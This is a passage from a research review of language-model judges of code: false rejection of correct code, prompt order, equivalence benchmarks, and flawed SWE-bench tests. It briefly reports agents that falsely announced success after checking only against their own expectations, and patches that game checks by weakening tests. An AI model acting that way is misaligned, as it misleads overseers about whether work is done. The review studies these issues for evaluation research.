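The match rate also depended on the type of bug. Across all models, explanations of missing-logic bugs matched the recorded type in 81% of cases, while 55% of explanations of excess-logic bugs named a different type. Judges may call many faults "missing logic", as in the digit example, which would raise the match rate for bugs that really are missing logic and lower it for the rest.

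### Are some of the objections fair?

Jin and Chen treat every standard solution as correct, but a judge can have a good reason to object to one if the task description is vague. The two main collections of tasks are HumanEval and MBPP. According to *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), HumanEval tasks come with a function signature, a description and example outputs, while MBPP consists of problems that crowd workers wrote for beginners. MBPP's descriptions are very short, averaging about 16 words per sentence according to *MHPP* (2024).

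That analysis also traced 10.6% of errors on MBPP to unclear descriptions and another 8.2% to missing constraints or wrong tests. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how many tasks are faulty. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) also reports that several problems in both collections have wrong tests or ambiguous descriptions that penalize reasonable interpretations. A judge could fairly object to the standard solution to the dictionary-merging task described earlier.

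The hand-checked part of MBPP has 427 problems, according to *ClarifyGPT* (2023). Jin and Chen's counts imply that they used more than 500 MBPP tasks, so at least about 80 came from outside that part.

With the verdict-only prompt, all five judges rejected a larger share of correct solutions on MBPP than on HumanEval. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP solutions and 26.2% of the correct HumanEval ones. MBPP's vaguer task descriptions are a plausible reason for the gap, though the collections differ in other ways too.

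Sparse task descriptions can't easily explain the rest of the rejections. Even on HumanEval, where the descriptions are fuller, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct functions. GPT-4o's rejection rate on HumanEval also rose from 26% to 73% under a stricter prompt, with the same descriptions. A stricter prompt could lead a judge to raise more fair objections as well as more false ones, but nearly half of all the complaints claimed that the code's logic was wrong. To learn how many objections were fair, someone would have to read a sample of the rejections alongside the task descriptions. Until then, MBPP's rates are best treated as upper limits on how often judges wrongly reject correct code.

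### Do newer judges reject less?

Four of Jin and Chen's five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from later in 2025. Results for newer judges vary more widely. False rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59% on Mahmud's circuit modules, and they were at least 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12% for GPT-5.5 on Deng and colleagues' harder contest problems. Strong models can therefore still reject a lot of correct code, but these tasks are too different from MBPP's beginner exercises for the figures to show a trend over time.

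A test outside programming suggests that some models are quick to reject. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models whether definitions of software terms were correct. GPT-5.2, without reasoning, caught 96.2% of the false definitions but also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning, was the only model to accept most of the correct definitions (74.6%), but it also accepted many false ones, including about half of those in one of the two groups.

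On other tasks, judges accept faulty work more often than they reject good work. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged formal specifications, which state in a precise mathematical language what a program must do. It had written them itself from descriptions of contest problems. It rejected 26 of the 336 good specifications (8%) and accepted 49 of the 191 faulty ones (26%). It could see a few test cases, which may have helped it recognize the good specifications.

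*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) had 14 models check whether programs had particular properties, such as always terminating. In one run, the models missed 1,069 violations and raised only 148 false alarms. The ratio depends on how many of the programs contained violations, so it can't be compared directly with a false rejection rate. Still, it suggests that models don't always look for faults too eagerly. The most common cause of the missed violations, at 44%, was failing to consider the inputs or paths that would trigger them.

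A model that checks whether a program always finishes has one exact property to consider and must find a way for it to fail. When a model judges ordinary code against a short English description, it has room to invent requirements, which may be one reason models so often reject correct code. None of the experiments here compared the two tasks using the same judge and the same programs.

### Why asking for reasons can hurt when reasoning helps

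Jin and Chen's results seem to conflict with Mahmud's finding that some judges reject correct code less often when they give a reason before the verdict. The order of the verdict and the reason probably explains much of the difference. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation or fix that followed could not have affected it. Something in the prompt itself must have made GPT-4o stricter.

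Asking a model to correct code may suggest that the code is wrong. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their longer prompts might suggest different standards to the judge, such as good practice or speed. If so, the experiment measured how judges respond when they expect to explain and repair code, rather than whether thinking about the code makes them more critical.

An earlier experiment provides better evidence because it used both orders on the same three collections. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on correct programs. Besides the three verdict-first prompts, they tried two that put the analysis first and did not ask for a fix. One told the judge to list the task's requirements, check the code against each and then decide. The other told it to describe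 what the program should do and what the code actually does, then compare the two before deciding.

These are GPT-4o's false rejection rates:

| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 47.6% | 36.3% | 37.5% |
| Verdict, then explanation | 78.0% | 61.8% | 50.0% |
| Verdict, then explanation and fix | 89.0% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| List and check the requirements, then verdict | 28.0% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
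| Compare the two descriptions, then verdict | 14.6% | 31.1% | 10.0% |

Both analysis-first prompts led to fewer false rejections than the prompt that asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, for all three models and all three collections. Compared with the prompt that asked only for a verdict, they did better in 14 of 18 cases, worse in three and the same in one. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on MBPP rose from 36.3% to 51.7% when it had to list the requirements. Listing requirements might encourage a judge to invent some when the description is short and vague.

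This experiment supports the explanation based on order but doesn't prove it, because the analysis-first prompts also dropped the request for a fix and gave more specific instructions about what to examine. Mahmud did separate order from instructions and found that changing the order alone helped the three judges he tested, but those judges were reading circuit designs.

The 2025 experiment also included no buggy programs. A prompt that makes a judge accept everything would have a false rejection rate of zero, so the lower rates could reflect leniency rather than better judgment, as GPT-4.1's did in Mahmud's test. The baseline is also uncertain, because GPT-4o with a verdict-only prompt rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval functions in the 2025 study but 26.2% in the 2026 one. A different version of GPT-4o or a small change in the prompt's wording might explain the difference.

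Putting analysis first is an established method. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CodeJudge*, had a model write a step-by-step analysis of the code and then decide from that analysis whether the code was correct. Crupi and colleagues tried the same approach with GPT-4-turbo, but kappa, their measure of agreement with the test results, stayed low with every prompt:

| Prompt | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
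| Verdict only | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Verdict and explanation | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| General step-by-step reasoning, then verdict | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| *CodeJudge*'s analysis, then verdict | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Kappa combines both kinds of error, so a judge could become much stricter or more lenient without a large change in its score. These results therefore don't contradict Jin and Chen's findings on false rejection, but they suggest that having a weak judge analyze the code first isn't enough to make it reliable.

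How a judge analyzes code also affects its verdicts. In Moon and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.0 Flash became stricter when it worked through its own test cases, but *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) reported better results when an agent followed a structured template for its reasoning. Without running any code, the agent correctly judged whether two real patches were equivalent 93% of the time, 7 percentage points more often than a model that answered in a single step.

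## What happens when correct code is written in an unusual way?

Models that reason step by step rarely reject correct code because of a renamed variable or a rearranged loop. They are much more likely to reject it when its algorithm differs from the one in the version they are comparing it with. Rare language features badly misled older models. There is very little evidence on how judges treat a company's own conventions.

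The table shows these four kinds of unusual code, using the function from the first section that counts the numbers between `lo` and `hi`:

| Kind of unusual code | Example |
|---|---|
| Odd names or layout | The list is called `q7`, and the whole function is on one line |
| Rearranged structure | A `while` loop does the work of the `for` loop |
| Different algorithm | The function sorts the list and uses binary search |
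| Rare features or house conventions | The function calls a helper that the project defines in another file |

Researchers already sort code clones (pieces of code that do the same job) in a similar way. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) lists clones that differ in layout, names and values, a few edited statements, or their whole approach.

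### What an equivalence test measures

Most of the evidence comes from equivalence tests, in which a model predicts whether two programs always give the same output. Labeling an equivalent pair as different is similar to rejecting correct code, with one program serving as the standard for the other.

Two programs can both be correct without being equivalent. The plain and binary-search counting functions can return different results when `lo` is above `hi`, which the specification rules out, so a model that sees only the code should call them different. Some tasks also allow several right answers. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 pairs that o4-mini repeatedly seemed to get wrong. The model was right about 17 of them and the label was wrong, mostly because the problem accepted more than one answer.

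Seeing both programs also draws the judge's attention to small changes, as in pair-wise judging. Equivalence tests therefore probably understate how often a judge given only a specification would reject a small rewrite. They may overstate how often it would reject a different algorithm, especially if the prompt leaves out the task description.

### Odd names and rearranged structure

Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026), in *SCRBench*, applied one to five small changes to 418 short Python functions from MBPP. Five of their nine kinds of change are harmless:

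- renaming the most common variable
- adding an unused assignment
- adding an `if` block that never runs
- swapping the two sides of a comparison, so that `a > b` becomes `b < a`
- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop

The other four change what the function does. Half of the test's 4,500 pairs were equivalent. Five models reasoned step by step before answering.

When instructed to reason, Qwen3-235B judged 99.7% of the pairs correctly, and its accuracy hardly changed between one edit and five. Without that instruction, its accuracy fell from 98.3% with one edit to 79.3% with five. GPT-4.1-nano, a much weaker model, called 88% of the equivalent pairs different. Removing a worked example whose answer was "no" from the prompt lowered that figure only to 69%. None of the five models tested was among the strongest in October 2026, when the benchmark appeared, so harmless edits of this size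 should give current models little trouble.

However, a model can judge pairs accurately without understanding each edit. Mistral Small 24B judged 94.7% of the pairs correctly, but it was right only 54.4% of the time when Saghatchian and colleagues asked which change had altered a function's behaviour.

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduces CETBench, a harder test built from Python solutions to programming-contest problems. Some of its pairs start as two copies of the same correct program. The researchers then apply one to five edits, each to a randomly chosen copy. When all the edits were harmless, GPT-4o labeled 3% of these pairs as different, and GPT-5.1 labeled 9.5% as different. Both models had labeled every unedited pair as equivalent.

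The judges in Crupi and colleagues' study rejected far more harmless rewrites, but they were older models and had only a description to compare the code with. Unusual names alone don't seem to be the main problem, since long random names made the judges in Moon and colleagues' study more lenient. The evidence doesn't cover odd layout, because Maveli and colleagues left out layout changes and SCRBench puts every program into the same format before testing.

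### A different algorithm

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 program pairs in six categories. Each category had 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent pairs, so random guessing would score 50%.

| How the equivalent pairs differ | Language | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables renamed | Python | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Separate solutions to one problem | Python | 67.3% | 84.2% |
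| Separate solutions, variables renamed | Python | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Instructions rewritten for speed | x86-64 assembly | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Work reorganized for a graphics processor | CUDA | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| Code with no effect removed | C | 47.9% | 68.8% |

Variable renaming was the easiest category. Separate solutions were harder, but renaming their variables as well made almost no further difference. The low scores on C are harder to interpret because those programs averaged 541 lines and counted as equivalent only if their internal values matched at corresponding points, which is stricter than giving the same output.

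The assembly pairs are the clearest case of correct code that looks wrong. In one pair, both programs count the 1 bits in a number. One loops through the bits, and the other uses a single processor instruction, `popcnt`. The software that made the equivalent pairs also proved them equivalent, so a model that labels one of these pairs as not equivalent is wrong.

| Judge | Equivalent assembly called different | Non-equivalent assembly accepted | Equivalent CUDA called different | Non-equivalent CUDA accepted |
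|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 30.5% | 0.5% | 72.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.5% | 1.0% | 72.0% | 6.0% |
| o1-mini | 50.0% | 1.5% | 97.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.0% | 5.5% | 91.5% | 7.0% |

Nearly all the errors were rejections. The low acceptance rates on CUDA don't show careful checking, because the non-equivalent pairs came from programs that do different jobs. In a further experiment, o3-mini compared two versions of a program that multiplies a matrix by a vector. The faster version has two commands that make parallel threads wait for one another. o3-mini correctly judged the versions equivalent, but it gave the same answer after the researchers created a bug by removing either command. It corrected its answer after a hint about the missing commands.

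The same problem appears in ordinary languages when the programs are written by different people. Sun and colleagues collected contest solutions in C++, Java and Python, and tested nine models on 500 problems, with the problem description included. When both programs in a pair were correct and in the same language, o4-mini, the best model, still judged them different in 16% to 20% of cases, and GPT-OSS-20B did so in 34% to 41%. Some weaker models had the opposite bias, and Mistral 7B accepted almost every pair, correct or not.

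o4-mini rejected 15% to 19% of pairs in which the two solutions were in different languages, about the same as when they were in the same language. A C++ program and a Python program share little text, so differences in wording alone can't explain most of its errors, although a model may give less weight to those differences when the languages differ.

CETBench gives results for a newer model. The table shows how often three models labeled a pair of solutions as different before any edits. That label is wrong if both solutions are correct and right if one is faulty.

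| Judge | Two correct solutions | One correct, one faulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 67% |
| GPT-5-nano | 29% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 85% |

GPT-5.1 caught about as many faulty solutions as GPT-5-nano but labeled many more pairs of correct solutions as different. Some of those answers may be fair, because Oza and colleagues left out the problem statement, which defines the inputs the programs have to handle.

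Unfamiliar algorithms can also make a model look better at finding bugs than it is. GPT-5.1 called 49.6% of pairs different when both solutions were correct, and 92.6% of the same pairs different after an edit broke one solution. The models' reasoning showed that for many of the correct "different" answers, they cited the choice of algorithm and missed the bug.

### Familiar names with new meanings

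Python lets a programmer reassign the names of its built-in functions. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used this to make correct code that looks wrong:

```python
len, print = print, len      # swap the two names

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
    len(print(x))            # correct after the swap
```

After the first line, `print` measures length and `len` prints. The usual `print(len(x))` would now print `x` itself and then crash.

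The researchers took 1,000 functions from public projects and added a swap of two names to each. They compared two versions of each function. One kept the original body, which the swap had made wrong, and the other exchanged the names in the body to match the swap. Every model assigned a higher probability to the wrong version, and in some model families the larger models did so more strongly.

They also showed chat models both versions and asked for the correct one. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 chose it less than 4% of the time, and two early Claude models chose it 10% to 18% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so these models strongly preferred familiar code. The models are now more than three years old. Few programmers would swap `len` and `print`, though the paper notes that some popular libraries redefine built-in names.

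In a less artificial case, Crupi and colleagues found that some judges rejected correct functions for using code that wasn't shown, even when it belonged to Java's standard library. A company's private helper functions could easily prompt the same complaint, since a judge that sees only one function can't look them up. But these complaints were among the less common ones, and the study doesn't separately measure how often judges wrongly reject code for following a company's own conventions.

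### Graders with a reference solution

Researchers adopted model judges partly to avoid penalizing unusual answers. Earlier automatic scores compared the words of a program with those of a reference solution. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) notes that correct code translations often scored poorly under this method when they were worded differently from the reference. A model can recognize that two different-looking programs do the same thing, but it may still reject correct code that uses a different method from the reference.

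Students solve the same programming assignment in different ways. In *Discovering Multiple Design Approaches in Programming Assignment Submissions* (2021), an instructor supplied one reference solution, and software found three approaches among 300 correct submissions. One used recursion, in which a function calls itself, and the other two used loops.

*Rubric Is All You Need* (2025) describes a model grader that gives marks for the steps of a selected solution. For a function that appears to check whether two words contain the same letters, students earn marks for creating an array of letter counts, adding the first word's letters and subtracting the second's. A program that sorted the letters of both words and compared the results would also be correct, but it would contain none of those steps, so the grader would need a separate rubric for it.

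The largest recent study, *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), shows that a reference solution can make a grader harsher. Models graded a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, and two people also marked each student's work. Gemini Flash-Lite's marks, out of 35, were on average 1.8 too low with the reference in the prompt and 3.3 too high without it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's were 7.4 too low with the reference, and removing it cut the model's average error by at least 3 marks. The researchers suggest that Qwen relied too heavily on the reference, but removing it barely changed the model's error on a second exam, in machine learning.

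These averages don't show whether the students who lost marks when graders had the reference had used unusual but valid methods or had made real mistakes that the reference exposed. Habibullah and colleagues state that they did not measure errors on valid but unconventional code, and the graders never ran any of the programs. To find out, researchers would have to sort fully correct submissions by method and compare the marks for each group.

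One possible remedy is to have the judge decide separately whether an answer is correct and whether it matches the reference. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a model judges written descriptions of algorithms for contest problems, and it must label each correct description as either the same as the official solution or different. These labels make clear that a different method can be right, though a judge could still wrongly reject an unfamiliar one.

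### Does unfamiliar code look wrong, or is it just hard?

A common explanation for these rejections is that how familiar the code is to a model affects its verdict. Researchers often measure familiarity with perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprise defined earlier, in bits per token. An average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 2³ = 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

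The best evidence for the explanation comes from studies of ordinary text. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity (more predictable) summaries more than human experts did. Model judges also tended to give lower scores when the article being summarized was less predictable, though the article's predictability shouldn't affect the quality of the summary. Experts' scores showed no such pattern. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), nearly all the models gave higher scores to more predictable answers, whether or not they had written those answers themselves.

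Familiarity may also explain much of why judges favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that this measured preference fell by 61% after accounting for how predictable each answer was to the judge. The paper warns that the same cause could make an answer both more predictable and better.

On programming tasks, familiarity doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were all highly predictable to the judge, and the preference remained. None of these four papers measured how often judges reject correct but unfamiliar code.

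Judges have some reason to rely on familiarity, because Ray and colleagues found that buggy lines were more surprising on average than other lines. Unfamiliar code can also be harder to follow. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites research showing that people take longer to read less predictable words. A false rejection alone therefore can't show whether a judge distrusted unfamiliar code or failed to understand it.

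The two explanations predict different verdicts on buggy programs, so researchers could separate them by writing both correct and buggy programs in a familiar and an unusual style:

| How the judge reacts to the unusual style | Correct programs | Buggy programs |
|---|---|---|
| It has trouble following the code | Rejected more often | Accepted more often |
| It treats unfamiliar code as wrong | Rejected more often | Rejected more often |

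Sun and colleagues' results for o4-mini suggest that it was both confused by harder programs and influenced by how similar the code looked. The share of equivalent pairs that it called different rose from 17% on the easiest contest problems to 46% on the hardest, and the share of non-equivalent pairs that it called equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33%, as we would expect if harder programs confused it. But o4-mini was also more likely to call two programs equivalent if their code was similar, whether or not they were equivalent. This effect was small, but it remained after the researchers accounted for difficulty, length and language.

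This is only indirect evidence about familiarity, because a program can resemble another program without being predictable to the judge. A better test would measure the judge's perplexity on each program and use tasks of equal difficulty.

Asking for evidence can also help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) instructs the judge to reject a program only if it can give an input on which the program fails and trace how the program reaches the wrong output. Deng and colleagues requested similar counterexamples. But a judge may correctly suspect a bug without being able to find an input that triggers it. Allowing the judge to abstain, as Mahmud did, lets it report that doubt.

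### Who bears the cost?

Researchers have measured how harsh grading instructions hurt students, but not whether students lose marks for using unusual methods. When Habibullah and colleagues told models to award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit if a task "does not run correctly", the average error rose to at least 8 marks out of 35 for 14 of 17 open models. Two of those, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, gave essentially every student zero, although neither had run any code. GPT-5.5 was much steadier, with its error rising from 2.4 marks to 4.4. Harsh grading could especially hurt students with unusual solutions, but the study doesn't test this.

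Engineers who tune code for speed probably face a higher risk that a judge will wrongly reject their work. The EquiBench results on assembly and CUDA are the closest measurement, but software, not engineers, produced that optimized code, and the models tested date from early 2025 or before. New algorithms probably carry the same risk, since a judge has no familiar version to compare them with, but no study described here has tested this. Crupi and colleagues found that judges underrated human-written code, but the human solutions may have covered harder tasks.

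The effect on models in training is also a prediction. When a judge's verdict is the reward, a correct but unusual program that the judge rejects earns the same score as a broken one. Training would then make the model use that method less often, even if the approach was faster or simpler. Testing this would require training one model on a judge's verdicts and another on test results, then comparing how many different correct methods each uses.

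## How does judging by reading compare with running tests?

Running a test gives firmer evidence than a judge's opinion, but only about the inputs it tries, and test suites also give many wrong results. Stronger tests have rejected up to a fifth of the patches that passed a leading benchmark, and audits of the same benchmark found many tests that reject valid solutions. In the most direct comparison so far, selecting patches with judges that only read them yielded correct ones more often than selecting them with model-written tests.

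### What each method can establish

The mutant of the counting function, which has `<` where it needs `<=`, fails a test that expects 1 for [1, 5, 9] and the range 2 to 5. A failed test proves a bug only if the expected answer follows from the specification. The correct binary-search version, for example, could fail a test with `lo` above `hi`, an input the specification rules out.

A passing test shows only that the program gives the expected result on the input it tries. The mutant passes any test in which the list doesn't contain `hi`. With the weakest tests, such as those for some of the CoderEval tasks described earlier, even an empty function passes.

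A judge can consider every input at once. It can conclude from the `<` alone that the mutant miscounts whenever `hi` is in the list, however long the list is. But this is only a prediction. The judge may be wrong about what the code does or what the specification requires, and its verdict can be just as confident when it is wrong.

Most studies of judges label a program correct if it passes the tests, so they can't show a judge doing better than the tests. Suppose 100 patches pass a test suite, but 15 of them contain bugs that the tests miss. A judge that rejects only those 15 is scored as having a false rejection rate of 15%, while one that accepts all 100 gets a perfect score. To find out whether the judge or the tests were right, researchers need other evidence, such as a stronger test suite or careful human inspection.

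### Wrong code that passes its tests

*Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) combines reading with running to search for missed bugs. Its system, ProbeGen, shows a model a generated solution and the reference solution to the same task. The model writes inputs on which the two might differ, and ProbeGen runs both programs on them. If the outputs match, the model sees them and tries again. The model doesn't have to work out the correct output, because the reference solution supplies it.

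They applied this to about 10,000 solutions that various models had written for LBPP, a collection of Python tasks. Of the solutions that passed LBPP's tests, ProbeGen showed that 24% behaved differently from the reference. Some differences don't matter, such as returning the same items in a different order when the task doesn't specify one, or treating negative numbers differently in a test for primes. In one pair, both functions counted a word ignoring case and disagreed only on text containing the Greek letter sigma. A model filtered out differences of this kind, and after allowing for the filter's mistakes, Allamanis and Yin put the share of wrong solutions at 18.7%. They had prompted for varied solutions with varied mistakes, so the share in ordinary code could be quite different.

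For changes to whole projects, most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench. Each task gives an agent a problem reported in a real Python project and the code from before the developers fixed it. The agent's patch counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the developers' fix and doesn't break certain older tests. The developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix, so these tests may not suit other solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have screened.

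Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three coding tools' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they made the fix. When the team ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. The team also had GPT-4o mini write tests to reveal differences in behaviour between each accepted patch and the developers' own, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches. They inspected 77 of these and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of the accepted patches were wrong.

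One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation off, SymPy refused to create an ordinary point because it mistakenly detected imaginary coordinates. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which let SymPy create ordinary points but also points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found more errors with stronger tests. GPT-5 wrote tests aimed at the code that each fix affects. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) that 30 leading agents had produced and the original tests had accepted. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

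In a task from Django, a web framework, the code must convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed a test with a numeric password.

Some of GPT-5's tests were wrong too. People who inspected them found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests depended on details of the developers' own fix. The 19.8% figure includes those tasks, with the tests corrected. Without those tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15.2%. A perfect judge scored against the original tests would have appeared to wrongly reject roughly 15% to 20% of the patches those tests passed.

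The bugs that got past the original tests were mostly unlike the mutants in many judge benchmarks. Yu and colleagues analysed 100 of the rejected patches and found 47 with wrong logic and 35 with incomplete fixes, but only 6 with boundary errors and 1 with an off-by-one error.

Even interpreting the test results can introduce mistakes. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the software that interprets SWE-bench's test output, which together exposed 169 patches that SWE-bench Verified had wrongly counted as passing.

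### Correct code that fails its tests

Tests can also require things that nobody asked for. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for descriptions that left out too much. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the test required a warning with specific wording. The library's developers had settled on that wording in a discussion that the agent couldn't see.

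The 61.1% is probably too high, as OpenAI acknowledges, because three developers labelled each task and one serious objection was enough to flag it. The figure is also a share of tasks, so it doesn't show how many valid patches the tests rejected.

The 500 tasks that passed this screening still had problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.

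The tests for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In a SymPy task, the developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks had serious faults. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed.

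OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, while engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% to be. The faults included overly strict tests and tests that checked too little.

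It isn't clear whether lenient or strict tests are more common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, found that lenient tests were the most frequent problem. One task was to let people register on a forum by invitation without giving an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers chose low test coverage as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. However, OpenAI's first filter examined records of failed attempts, which may have made strict tests easier to find than lenient ones.

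Few audits measure both error rates on the same patches. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports one by the company Datacurve, which had ten model configurations attempt 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks three times each. A model judge then decided which patches solved the problem. By its verdicts, the benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. The audit counts every mistake by the judge as a mistake by the tests, which is the reverse of the usual weakness.

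### Tests written by models

A team without good tests can ask a model to write some. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on 619 problems from real projects. Coding agents wrote a test suite for each problem. The researchers ran every suite on the faulty code, the developers' fix and other patches, which averaged 45 correct and 89 incorrect per problem.

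| Model | Recognized the developers' fix | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

A suite recognized the developers' fix if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code. The last column is the share of problems for which the suite did this and also classified every patch in the pool correctly. This standard is strict because a suite misses it with one mistake in more than 130 patches.

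The acceptance rates are more useful for comparing tests with judges. These suites failed to accept between a third and three fifths of the correct patches, so running model-written tests doesn't avoid false rejection. Some of those failures were runs that produced no usable result. Lu and colleagues had also removed problems that were consistently easy for models, so the rates would probably be better on an ordinary mix.

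The study's findings are limited because it treats a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, which can require behaviour that the problem report doesn't specify. In a task from Caddy, a web server, the fix had to let a setting called `default_bind` hold several network addresses. The official tests checked the order of the addresses, which GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests did not. Each suite had added a requirement that was not in the problem report, but the benchmark counted both differences as errors in GPT-5.6 Sol's suite.

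An agent that misunderstands a task can build the same misunderstanding into its tests. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that agents that failed long programming tasks often stopped early and announced success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

### Choosing a patch without running it

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* compares judging patches by reading them with running tests on the same patches. Two small models each wrote 16 patches for every task in SWE-bench Verified, and each method chose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project beforehand and wrote a set of tests, a patch of its own and a rubric (a grading checklist). GPT-5, set to reason only briefly, did all the judging. Neither Claude nor GPT-5 had access to the official tests, which determined whether the chosen patch was correct.

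| Way of choosing | Runs the patches? | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | no | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Claude's tests | yes | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to Claude's patch | no | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge sees only the problem and the patch | no | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Judge uses Claude's rubric | no | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Official tests | yes | 51.4% | 65.6% |

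The rubric items cover whether the patch changes the right files, meets the description, avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and should run as intended. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and the score is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. With items weighted 3, 3, 2 and 1, a patch that misses only the item weighted 2 scores 7/9, or 0.78.

Even the judge that saw only the problem and the patch did slightly better than Claude's tests. This doesn't show that reading is better than running tests in general, since a model that writes better tests could reverse the order. Tests need a working setup, and all the patches for a task scored zero if Claude failed to produce a usable test file. Several patches can also pass the same tests, which leaves them tied.

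The table treats the official tests as correct, so it can't show whether a judge was ever right when it disagreed with them. A smaller analysis covered patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classed 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, for example because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It classed the other 46% as unhelpful, often because the rubric required one particular solution. This suggests that judges notice some bugs that tests miss, but the evidence is weak because nobody confirmed the objections by running the code.

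*SWE-RM* describes a model trained to read the full record of an agent's work and estimate the probability that the agent solved the problem. When it chose among 32 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-Flash's success rate rose from 51.6% to 62.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-Max's rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. The record can include the output of commands that the agent ran, so this judge may have had some execution results. Its training labels also came from tests, so it learned to predict test results even when they were wrong.

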